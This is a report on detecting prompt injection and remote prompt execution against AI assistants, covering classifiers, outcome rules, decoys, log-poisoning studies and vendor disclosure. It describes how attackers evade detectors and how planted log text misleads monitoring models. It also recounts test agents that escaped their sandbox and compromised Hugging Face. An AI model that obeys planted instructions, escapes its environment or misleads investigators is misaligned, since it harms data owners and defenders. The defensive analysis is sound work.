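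Agent Detector's biggest weakness is timing, because it normally scans once an hour, whereas in the tests it scanned within seconds of each agent's start. Many AI services share their network addresses with unrelated websites, so the program can recognise these services only while Windows stores the name it looked up, which it does for one to five minutes. The hourly scans will usually miss an agent that keeps one such connection open all afternoon.

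An agent that connects intermittently to a service that has its own addresses is easier to catch. Agent Detector detected such an agent in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. If each hourly scan has the same chance of detecting the agent, one that works for eight hours has about a 98% chance of being detected at least once, and one that works for an hour has a 38% chance.

Agent Detector completely missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a Linux system running on the Windows laptop, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. Agents that run in a supplier's cloud leave no traces on the laptop, and the study excludes them.

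A scan takes about 0.15 seconds, so a company loses little by trying the program. When it finds an unapproved tool, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge and doesn't block anything. It also records every scan, so the company can notice when a laptop stops reporting. To protect privacy, it never reads prompts or files, so it can show that an agent was on the laptop but not what the agent did. To learn that, an investigator would need the laptop's EDR records, or the agent's conversation history if the employee hasn't deleted it.

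## How can an attack be detected when there is no malware to find?

A complete log helps only if someone knows what to look for, and an attacker's prompts can look just like an employee's. Defenders have four main ways to tell them apart.

| Method | How it works | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | A model scores text for instructions aimed at an AI | It blocks a supplier's form before the assistant reads it | Attackers reword the text until it passes, and harmless text sets it off |
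| Outcome rule | Software raises an alert on a dangerous result, whatever caused it | A coding agent opens a file of cloud passwords | Honest work sometimes needs the same action |
| Comparison of request and actions | Software checks each step against what the user asked for | An assistant opens acquisition notes while filling in a form | Requests are vague, and agents stray without any attacker |
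| Decoy | Any use of a fake file or credential raises an alert | An agent tries a fake database key | The attacker ignores the decoy, or an honest agent uses it |

### Classifiers that look for injected instructions

The simplest filters search for known phrases. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes these as fast and precise on familiar wording, but a paraphrase gets past them. A classifier is a model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, so it handles new wording better. It scores each text, and the defender chooses the threshold above which to block the text or raise an alert.

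Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested classifiers on web pages, most of them with injections that a working browser agent had encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. Each page has a twin without the injection, so a classifier can't do well just by recognising suspicious topics. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, used single prompts instead, including 1,472 harmless ones that discuss security or otherwise resemble an attack. The table shows some of the results, with detection rates for web pages calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm figures.

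| Classifier | Test | Attacks detected | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Web pages (HTML) | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Web pages (HTML) | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Web pages (HTML) | about 80% | 4.0% |
| ProtectAI | Prompts | 86% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | Prompts | 94% | 80.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Prompts | 37% | 15.2% |

The test favors BrowseSafe-Guard because Chen and colleagues built it and trained it on other pages from the same collection. Its false alarm rate rose to 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format.

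The prompts that caused the false alarms were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer. But a security team's own emails and reports are full of similar language. Shire and Kim also trained three classifiers themselves and tried every threshold. None could keep a high overall score while flagging fewer than 10% of the harmless security prompts from public sources. Many of the errors had near-certain scores, so a stricter threshold would not have removed them.

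Results also vary greatly with the type of text. ProtectAI's classifier flagged about a fifth of the difficult harmless prompts, but *MUZZLE* (2026), which tested it on what web agents see in a browser, reports a false-alarm rate above 98%. A company therefore has to test a classifier on its own documents before relying on a published score.

All these tests used fixed attacks, but a real attacker can change the wording and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gave an automated attacker each detector's score after every attempt. The attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacker either.

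Few criminals can see a detector's score, so that test was unusually hard on the defence. Chen and colleagues instead let their attacker learn from the agent's behaviour. When the BrowseSafe-Guard detector protected a small Gemini model, it blocked 94.5% of the pages containing the original injections. But with up to 64 attempts per task, the attacker succeeded in 84.2% of tasks, compared with 93.6% without the detector. The detector also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 97.9% to 91.2%. The choice of model made more difference than the detector, since the same attacker succeeded in only 30.7% of tasks against an unprotected Claude Sonnet 5.

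A criminal could realistically make 64 attempts at an attack like ChatMate by practising in a private account, as Lahav did. BrowseSafe-Guard did raise the attacker's average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, which would give the vendor more failures to notice.

A classifier that judges each text separately has its best chance of detecting remote prompt execution (RPE) in the first document, because the questions that follow are ordinary and contain little for it to flag.

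### Rules on outcomes

An attacker can word an instruction in countless ways, but can't steal a password without reading it. Outcome rules therefore detect the result, such as a password being read, regardless of the instruction that caused it.

Elastic argues for such rules in a review of the intrusion at Hugging Face. It warns against "whole-tool trust", or exempting everything an approved program does. If a company exempts Claude Code to reduce alerts, an attacker who hijacks the agent gets the same exemption.

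Elastic recommends silencing only specific noisy actions, such as repeated package installations on machines that build software. Alerts for four outcomes should stay on even when an approved agent is responsible:

- a program that processes outside data starts a command shell, a downloader or a decoder;
- a program collects credentials;
- somebody uses those credentials, for example to list secrets in a cloud account;
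- a recently created program, or one connected to an AI tool, contacts an unusual address.

Elastic also lists signs that an AI agent is at work, such as repeating a command that has already succeeded. It treats them only as context for an alert, which makes sense because a company's own agents probably do the same things.

Elastic, which sells these rules, replayed the intrusion with mock data but did not measure how many attacks the rules catch. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides independent support for checking results. It tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks from an attacker that adapted. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Checking answers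 would probably be harder in a company, because the experimenters had planted the secrets and knew what to look for, while nobody can list every sentence in a mailbox that would be harmful if leaked.

The main weakness of outcome rules is that legitimate agents also produce the same outcomes, as the Sophos data on coding agents showed. The rules also need a record of the outcome. Elastic's rules run on a company's own computers and cloud accounts, so they are much better suited to detecting agentjacking than ChatMate.

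A harmful outcome can also build up gradually. An agent that reveals one character of a password in each reply may never trigger a rule that examines replies separately. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) instead estimate how much each reply reveals and add up the estimates over the conversation. In 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, the running total caught attacks that separate checks missed. The evidence is preliminary, from a small test they designed themselves, but the idea fits RPE because each answer may look routine even when the conversation as a whole looks suspicious.

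### Comparing the request with what the agent did

A person can see that notes about an acquisition are unrelated to John's form, and researchers have built several systems meant to automate that judgement.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to copy a software release from a website to GitHub. Hidden instructions on the website make the agent add the attacker's access key to the user's GitHub account and, after it has done more of the real task, clear its own memory. An auditor might notice only the empty memory and miss the key, which still lets the attacker in.

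AgentTracer starts from an event that somebody has already found suspicious and works backwards:

1. It finds the last user request before the event and takes the part of the log between them.
2. It uses the agent's written reasoning to link each tool call to the information that led to it.
3. It works out what the request allows, including unstated steps that the task needs, such as finding a file before sending it.
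4. It marks every call whose action, target or conditions fall outside those limits.
5. It follows the marked calls back from the suspicious event. If they begin with outside content, such as a web page, it reports that content as the source of the injection.

For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a payroll file and send the summary to a named auditor, but only if the total exceeds $1 million. The agent may read the file, although the user never explicitly asked it to. Anyone other than the auditor would be the wrong target for the summary, and sending it when the total is only $900,000 would break the user's condition.

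Yao and colleagues mixed 600 successful attacks into five months of ordinary logs. AgentTracer recognised 97.3% of them as injections and traced 94.2% to the exact log line where the hostile text came in. On a separate set of 100 attacks, it found the right line for 94%, compared with 70% for the coding agent Codex working directly from the logs. Most of the gain seems to come from spelling out what the user allowed. When the researchers had a language model judge each step directly instead, accuracy fell from 91% to 64%.

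These results are good for an investigation, but they don't show that AgentTracer could find attacks unaided, because the researchers gave it the suspicious event each time. A separate test on 100 logs without attacks shows how hard that would be. AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5%. Each log had about four steps, so if the errors were evenly spread, roughly one harmless request in eight would contain a false mark. AgentTracer also marked 25 steps in which the agent really had strayed from the request, but without an attacker's help. A SOC that investigated every marked step would therefore have to check 38 of the 394 steps.

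AgentTracer also needs a log of the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. Without the reasoning, it can link calls only by their order, which reduced its accuracy from 91% to 74%. AgentTracer covers only attacks that lead to a tool call, so it would miss the hidden sentence that made a model end a summary with "marigold". It also doesn't follow what a program does after an agent starts it. In ChatMate, it could not have traced the escape from the sandbox, but it might have traced the later searches of John's mailbox if Microsoft kept suitable logs. John's employer could not have run AgentTracer because Copilot's audit log contains neither the reasoning nor the text.

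While an agent is still working, a method called MELON runs it a second time on the same outside content, but replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to the content rather than the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that an adaptive attacker beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with that knowledge.

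### Decoys

A decoy is a fake file, credential or system that nobody needs for their work, so any use of it is suspicious. Defenders also call decoy systems honeypots and decoy credentials canaries or honeytokens. They can use decoys to detect attacks without keeping a list of attack phrases or guessing what the user wanted.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against AI agents trying to export records from a mock database. In a first trial, decoys sat beside a real leaked key. The agent took the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model to compare three set-ups:

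| Set-up | Records exported | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak, and the decoy added a warning. The decoy worked only where the attacker was already going to look. The test used a small model as the attacker and told it where to look, so a more capable one might behave differently.

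Chauhan and Revankar give a formula for decoys mixed with real credentials. With *m* real credentials, *k* decoys and a probability *β* that the detector misses a stolen decoy, an attacker who steals one at random triggers an alert with probability

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*).

With two real keys, eight decoys and a 5% miss rate, the chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. The formula assumes the attacker can't tell real keys from fake ones. If a nearby label shows which key opens the customer database, the chance can fall to almost zero. Attackers' tools can also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI tool that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when given specific clues, compared with 19% without them.

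A newer problem is that legitimate AI agents can trigger decoy alerts. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent used a decoy key it found instead of the correct key in its instructions, and lost its access. A decoy alert is therefore strong evidence of an attack, but not proof. Ghifiardi recommends a limited, reversible response, such as the 15-minute suspension used in the experiments.

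Ordinary decoy documents may not work with an assistant like Copilot. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that many of them contact a server when somebody opens them, but that marks tied to a file's format usually disappear when software extracts the text. An assistant that reads only extracted text might never cause the file to contact the server. A company could instead set an alert for any audit log entry that names the decoy file.

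The company would have to choose the decoy file carefully, because Copilot searches by topic. If an employee asked a legitimate question about mergers, Copilot might find a fake merger memo and even report the merger as fact. A file with dull contents and a tempting title would do less damage, but the company should still try some ordinary questions first to see how often the file appears.

### Why a good detector can still swamp its users

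Suppose an AI provider handles 200,000 sessions a day, and attackers control two of them. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless sessions. These rates are close to those of BrowseSafe-Guard at its stricter setting, which catches between 83% and 97% of fixed attacks, depending on the page format, with about 1% false alarms.

The detector flags 1% of the 199,998 harmless sessions, which is about 2,000 false alarms a day. It also catches 90% of the 2 attacks, for an average of 1.8 true alarms a day. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 167 hours, a full day's work for about 21 analysts. This is the base-rate problem, in which attacks are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless sessions produces far more false alarms than true ones.

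Catching every attack would add only 0.2 true alarms a day. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more, but the rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009% for half of the alarms to be real.

Chen and colleagues had a similar problem while collecting their pages. A working classifier or a list of suspicious phrases picked out about 1.1 million candidates, but three language models judged that only 5.3% of them contained a real injection. This shows how much harmless material can look suspicious, though the figure isn't the classifier's own error rate, because the phrase list was deliberately broad.

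One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when two different signals both flag a session. If each signal flags 1% of harmless sessions and 90% of attacks, and the two are independent, together they flag 0.01% of harmless sessions and 81% of attacks.

| | One signal | Two independent signals | Two related signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 2,000 | 20 | 400 |
| True alarms a day | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
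| Share of alarms that are real | 0.09% | 7.5% | about 0.4% |

The last column assumes that a fifth of the harmless sessions that trigger one signal also trigger the other. This could easily happen if, for example, a lawyer checking a company before an acquisition uploads one contract, asks 30 questions about it and opens dozens of confidential files. This one harmless task would trigger both a signal for long sessions and a signal for sensitive files.

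This reduces true alarms much less. If each signal catches 90% of attacks, both must catch at least 80%. But an attacker who knows about the signals can lower those rates, and has to avoid only one of the two to escape an alarm that needs both. Elastic similarly warns that rules requiring a sequence of events are easier to evade than rules on a single outcome. Two classifiers that process the same text are an especially poor pair, because the same rewording may evade both.

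A reasonable compromise is to investigate any rare and serious event, such as the use of a decoy, even if it is the only signal, and to require corroboration only for weak signals that ordinary work often triggers.

Smaller companies have fewer false alarms to check. If the insurance broker's 600 employees had 2,000 Copilot sessions a day, one signal would give 20 false alarms a day, and requiring two independent signals would cut that to one every five days. The broker's two analysts could check every one of those.

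### A detection plan for remote prompt execution

The signals below are based on how ChatMate worked. No public test has measured them against an RPE attack, so they are all hypotheses. A customer could try the first four with Copilot's audit log. The others need records that only the vendor has.

| Who could use it | Possible signal | Why RPE might cause it | Harmless causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Many turns after one file upload | The attacker keeps asking questions | A long or difficult document |
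| Customer | Searches unrelated to the request | The attacker wants more than the form needs | Copilot finds loosely related items |
| Customer | A burst of access to sensitive files | The attacker looks for the most valuable data | An audit, a renewal or an acquisition |
| Customer | A decoy file in the log | The attacker searches for passwords or secret deals | An honest question on the same topic |
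| Vendor | New searches that follow a program's output, with no new message from the user | The attacker's prompts arrive as program output | A task in several steps that uses code |
| Vendor | A session that reaches its turn limit after one user request | The loop runs until Copilot stops it | A large calculation that keeps failing |
| Vendor | A connection from the machine under the sandbox to an unfamiliar address | The attacker needs a channel in both directions | Maintenance or a new internal service |

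The first signal is the least certain for a customer. In the loop that Rubrik Zero Labs describes, the victim types only one request, so the audit log might record the whole attack as a single exchange with a long list of files. An alert that counts only turns could miss it, so the broker should also count the items Copilot opens for each request.

The connection from the host is probably the vendor's best signal. It doesn't depend on the wording of any prompt, and a host that runs sandboxes should need to reach fairly few addresses. But it would catch only attacks that escape the sandbox, so it would have missed Reprompt.

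A vendor can also monitor the model's internal activity. Chauhan and Revankar trained a probe on this activity to recognise attempts to obtain credentials before the model writes anything. The probe separated these attempts from harmless prompts almost perfectly and flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones, but this was in a laboratory where they knew where the credentials were. Detecting RPE would be harder, because a probe would have to recognise that an ordinary question came from the wrong person.

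The broker can begin with a month of past records, about 40,000 sessions. Its analysts could set the thresholds for unrelated searches and for sensitive files so that each flags 1%, or 400 sessions. If the signals are independent, about four sessions should trigger both. If 60 do, the signals are related, and the analysts should find out why before switching on an alert. If most of the 60 are policy renewals, comparing employees with colleagues who do the same job may work better than using one threshold for everybody.

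This check measures false alarms but not whether the analysts would detect an attack. To test that, a colleague could upload a harmless form from a test account and then ask Copilot about unrelated confidential files created for the test. The analysts could see whether that session stands out from the other 40,000. The test would imitate the attack imperfectly, because the colleague's questions would reach Copilot as typed messages and ChatMate's did not.

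An alert might still come too late to stop the theft, because audit entries can take time to appear. Microsoft, as the vendor, can act during the session. In a test on Google's cloud, Ghifiardi's system blocked an attacker about 0.3 seconds after they began logging in to a decoy, while all 100 requests from another client went through. Microsoft is also the only party that can safely replay the whole ChatMate loop on its own hosts and tell customers which audit entries the loop leaves.

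## Can AI tools do the monitoring?

An AI provider with 2,000 false alarms a day would need about 21 analysts to check them, which is a reason to use a language model instead. The best public evidence that this can work comes from an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI tools helped the company find the intruder and reconstruct what had happened. But these tools have to read text that attackers write, and three studies from 2026 show that such text can mislead them.

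### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the agents escaped their isolated test environment and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July.

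Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the compromise to language-model triage, in which a model reads security records and separates the important ones from the routine ones. The company noticed the compromise when its system connected several weak signals, none of which was enough to reveal the intruder alone. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* includes extracts from the company's later timeline, which describe thousands of such signals across several systems, mostly from failed attempts.

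But detection was slow, and the agents were inside for about two and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools produced alerts, but that these never received a high enough priority and nobody had a full view of the attack while it was happening. This fits the company's first account if the triage flagged the compromise late or without enough urgency.

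The disclosure doesn't say when the first alert appeared or when anyone acted on it. The company now has high-severity signals page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that an alert may have waited over the weekend. Even a half-day wait would have been serious, because by OpenAI's account the agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

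OpenAI also had warnings that it didn't fully act on. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network scanning. Staff traced it to a test of the agents, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take a compromised service offline, yet testing resumed on 7 July and agents reached the internet the next day. A better detector would have made little difference, because people saw the alerts and misjudged them.

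The incident provides stronger evidence for using AI to investigate attacks than to detect them. Hugging Face gave its analysis agents a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. This took hours, and the company estimates that it would normally have taken days. The intruder had also encoded much of its data. noze reports that decoding it with a language model's help revealed four times as many exposed secrets as a plain search of the logs.

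Some of these findings have outside support. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. But the disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis agents. The investigators also had unusually good evidence because they had recovered some of the intruder's logs from an outside machine it used as a base.

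The agents left many ordinary traces too. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, collected stored credentials and connected an outside machine to the company's private network. Elastic could match its existing detection rules to the stages of the intrusion. John's employer, by contrast, might have had a single audit entry listing files. A language model can connect weak signals only if somebody has recorded them, so the Hugging Face case is little evidence of whether AI triage would catch an attack like ChatMate.

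### Refusals during an incident

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. An investigator and an attacker may send a model the same material, so a filter based only on the material will block both.

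Anthropic had deliberately accepted some false alarms. In a 30 June statement quoted by The Stack, it said that its cybersecurity classifiers would trigger on some requests that were probably harmless.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Running it in-house also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident, and adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

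Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, warns in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that a provider might even flag a defender's account during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the advice to have a tested fallback is still sound. Bianco (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm.

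Providers do offer defenders special access, and some of it predates the intrusion:

- In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme for defensive work.
- In April, OpenAI added levels to the programme, with stricter identity checks for more capable tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the top level included a model with fewer restrictions, after some partners had complained of refusals.
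- In June, OpenAI began to let approved security vendors use such a model in their products for customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that, after the intrusion, Diana Kelley of Noma Security said no leading provider offered a verified route for incident responders. That seems too strong, given OpenAI's Trusted Access programme. But companies have to apply for the programme, so it is not much use to one that discovers during an attack that it needs access. OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the intrusion.

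The same problem came up again in October. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece by two law students, describes a 48-hour attack on OpenCode, which makes a coding tool. Commercial models helped the company at first and then refused. OpenCode had already applied to OpenAI's programme, and by luck OpenAI accepted it during the attack. The piece says that Anthropic also has a programme, and proposes an emergency service that would give victims monitored access for perhaps 72 hours.

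For now, a company that expects to need this access should apply before an incident. A firm as small as the insurance broker probably won't want to run a large model itself, but it can ask its security supplier whether the supplier has approved access.

### Logs that mislead the model reading them

A log often contains text that an outsider chose, such as the username in a failed login or the address of a requested web page. An attacker can therefore place instructions in a company's logs without breaking into its systems. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers, and misleading Hugging Face's investigators would not obviously have helped with that, but a criminal would have reason to mislead investigators.

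Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested how well this works on three SOC tasks: labelling a log entry as harmless or malicious, summarising it, and recommending a response. They used one small model, gpt-4o-mini, and 200 artificial log entries per condition. In the 120 entries that recorded attacks, they inserted text meant to hide the attack. They tried four kinds of text against four defence modes:

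- **Naive:** the model receives the log with no protection.
- **Structured:** labels surround each field, and the model's instructions say that the contents are untrusted data.
- **Sanitised:** a filter also removes suspicious phrases.
- **Constrained:** the model receives structured input, and its answer must take one of a few fixed forms.

The table shows how often the inserted text succeeded, averaged over the four kinds.

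| Defence mode | Labelling | Summary | Recommended response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Structured | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Sanitised | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Constrained | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

Results varied widely around the averages. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. Text written as if by the company's own security staff got the unprotected model to label 68% of the attacks harmless. Text that imitated the structure of the log misled the model in 96% of unprotected summaries and 38% of those in the constrained mode.

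The misleading summaries usually left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it harmless outright, so software that searched summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. A model can be wrong in many more ways when it writes a free-form summary than when it chooses a label.

Limiting the model to a fixed list of answers doesn't solve the problem either. In labelling, false claims of authority hid 33% of attacks in the constrained mode, compared with 15% in the structured mode. The model still reads the planted text before it picks from the list.

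The study used artificial logs and a single, now old model, so its percentages are a poor guide to current products. The ranking of the tasks may be more reliable, but nobody has shown that it is.

### When the model can also act

A model that only labels logs can mislead an analyst, but one that can run commands may also run the attacker's. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) studied agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and can then fix them. Shah planted 32 instructions in realistic records, tested each five times on eight models, and intercepted the commands before they could run. The table shows how often each model tried to run the planted command exactly as written.

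| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told to report only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Once the agent was told not to carry out fixes, most of the models almost never tried to run the planted command, but Llama still did in almost a third of trials. Removing the tool that runs commands would have stopped all of those attempts.

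Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tried the planted command and recognised the injection in 72% of trials, but in 19% of trials it tried some other command that Shah classed as dangerous. It did this in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text still influenced it. Gemini once spotted the suspicious part of a command, removed it and tried to run the rest.

Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 instructions planted in logs and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text outside a log. The surrounding timestamps and error messages seem to have made the instructions look routine.

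Shah wrote the planted instructions by hand and gave the agents tools that accept any command, which a careful company would not do. The models are also several generations behind the current ones. Still, the four open-weight models in the test ranged from 11.9% to 86.2%, a spread that matters to anyone who follows Hugging Face's advice to keep an open-weight model ready. GLM-5.2 was not among them. A team that picks a model because it won't refuse to analyze attack data should also test whether it follows instructions planted in that data.

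### Evidence from a suspect's computer

In a forensic investigation, the suspect may have written most of the evidence. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, planted plain-text notes on disk images, which are complete copies of a computer's storage, and had a small model, gemma-4-12b, examine them. They report three demonstrations:

1. The disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note that called them triceratopses. Asked for pictures of rhinos, the model answered that there were none, and cited the note.
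2. A note led the model to write a false warning on the investigator's computer that the evidence was corrupt.
3. A note led the model to contact an outside address, which could have alerted the suspect. The model considered that the note might be an attack and complied anyway.

The first attack worked because the forensic software passed the model only text, not the photographs. When the researchers included the photographs, the same model detected that the note contradicted them.

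Each demonstration was a single run, so the study gives no success rates. In other tests, the model often failed to find the note, and the notes misled larger models less often. The researchers have not yet tested large commercial products.

Their warning about human review applies more widely than their numbers do. If a document contains white-on-white text, like the "marigold" instruction in the supplier's report, a reviewer who checks the model's conclusion against the visible page could approve it without seeing what caused it. Breitinger and colleagues recommend treating the model's output as a hypothesis to verify.

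### How much authority to give the tool

These results support using a language model to read a wide range of material quickly, while giving it very little power to make decisions. When a decision depends on the model's answer, that answer should be narrow, such as a label and the number of the supporting record. Summaries are convenient for background, but an analyst shouldn't dismiss an alert because of one.

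The model should also be unable to close an alert. A simple rule would let it raise an alert's priority but never lower it. Even if an attacker planted text calling the activity harmless, the alert would keep at least the priority that the ordinary rules gave it. This could also help with the problem at Hugging Face, where the signals existed but their priority stayed too low. However, people would save less time, and an attacker could try to overwhelm them with urgent alerts.

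Changes to systems need a person's approval, and the tool's permissions should enforce this, since an instruction in a prompt may not. In the forensic study, read-only access would have prevented the false warning and the outside connection, but not the wrong answer about the rhinos. Approval can also become a formality if the software lets an investigator approve all future actions with one click, as it did in that study. The tool can page a responder without approval, because somebody loses only a few minutes of sleep if the page is false.

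Each conclusion should link to the raw records behind it, including the exact text the model received. These links matter most when the conclusion is that something is harmless, because nobody is likely to look at it again. In the rhino case, a link to the photographs would have exposed the mistake in seconds.

People should also check a sample of the alerts that the model ranked low. If they read 10% of those alerts, they have only a 10% chance of seeing any particular attack among them. Adding known test attacks helps, as it does when checking a log. If planted text fools the model 15% of the time, 20 independent tests have a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure. The team has to run these tests on the model it uses. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted 92% success for crude orders that never worked on the real model's labels.

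The broker may not need AI triage yet, since its two analysts can read 20 flagged sessions a day. The analysts are more likely to want help with a single suspicious document. If an employee reports a form like John's, they should not ask Copilot to explain it, because Copilot would read the hidden instructions with an analyst's access to company data.

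## What must vendors watch for and tell their customers?

A customer's analysts and models can search only the records the customer has. With a hosted assistant, which runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor has the rest, including sandbox activity and the host's outgoing connections. The vendor can also compare records across customers.

If a criminal sends John's form to 40 companies, each company sees at most one odd session and would probably blame Copilot's loose searching. But the vendor could see 40 sessions lead to the same unfamiliar address within a week.

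### What a vendor can do with its evidence

In August 2026, Varonis, the company that published Reprompt, published two more attacks that show what a vendor could look for. CoSnitch affected the personal version of Microsoft Copilot, and RovoBlast affected Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's Jira and Confluence work software. Like Reprompt, both began with a genuine link that carried the attacker's prompt. The assistant then sent data out by opening a web address that contained the data.

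According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), that last request looks the same on the network as Copilot's other page requests. But the vendor has the conversation, so it can check whether the address came from the user, a search result or the model itself. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm PromptArmor, which got data out of Rovo through an uploaded file instead of a link, blamed the lack of such a check. The check would raise some false alarms, because assistants also compose addresses for legitimate reasons. Addresses that contain text from a user's private files should be much rarer, but an attacker can hide the text by having the assistant encode it first.

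A vendor can also search its past records as soon as a researcher reports a flaw, since the report explains what to look for. In RovoBlast, the attacker's prompt was part of the link, so Atlassian's web servers may well have logged the prompt each time somebody opened the link. Atlassian could have searched those logs for the prompt and picked out the sessions in which Rovo then contacted an outside address. Neither Atlassian's public summary of RovoBlast nor Microsoft's advisory on CoSnitch mentions such a search.

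A vendor that waits until the fix to search its logs may miss earlier attacks. Atlassian took 246 days to fix RovoBlast after receiving the report. If a vendor keeps the relevant logs for 90 days and searches them only on the day of the fix, it covers 37% of those 246 days and none of the time before the report. If it saves the logs on the day the report arrives and watches for the same pattern until the fix, it covers all 246 days plus the 90 days before the report.

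Looking for variants of a known flaw is harder. CoSnitch was the third Copilot flaw that Varonis published in 2026, after Reprompt and SearchLeak, and all three began with a click on a link that looked legitimate. Microsoft already had the CoSnitch report when Reprompt became public in January, yet CoSnitch stayed open until August, so fixing one route evidently did not close the other. Similarly, Microsoft tried to fix EchoLeak in April 2025 and found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

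Vendors can also learn from flaws found in other vendors' products. Reprompt was public for six months before Atlassian closed a very similar route into Rovo. Aim Security told Goldman that it held back its account of EchoLeak until Microsoft had fixed the flaw, in the hope that other vendors with similar flaws "will wake up".

Vendors can also pay outsiders to look for flaws. Atlassian paid $6,000 for the RovoBlast report through Bugcrowd, a platform where companies reward researchers for reporting flaws. But bounties are of limited use unless vendors deal with the reports promptly. Atlassian took two months to confirm and rank the RovoBlast report. PromptArmor received a case number within two days of its report on Rovo, wrote again twice, and published after 74 days without hearing anything more. Aim's co-founder attributed part of the EchoLeak delay to finding the right teams at Microsoft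 and explaining a new kind of flaw to them.

### Four disclosures compared

Microsoft and Atlassian have handled disclosure very differently from case to case. In the table, the RovoBlast dates come from the researcher loacker's own record, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, and the EchoLeak identifier comes from TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The last row concerns the fault that made Copilot's audit log omit files.

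| Case | Report and fix | Identifier | What the vendor told customers | What the vendor said about past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January to June 2025, about five months | CVE-2025-32711 | An advisory: critical, no action needed | Microsoft acted "before our customers were impacted" |
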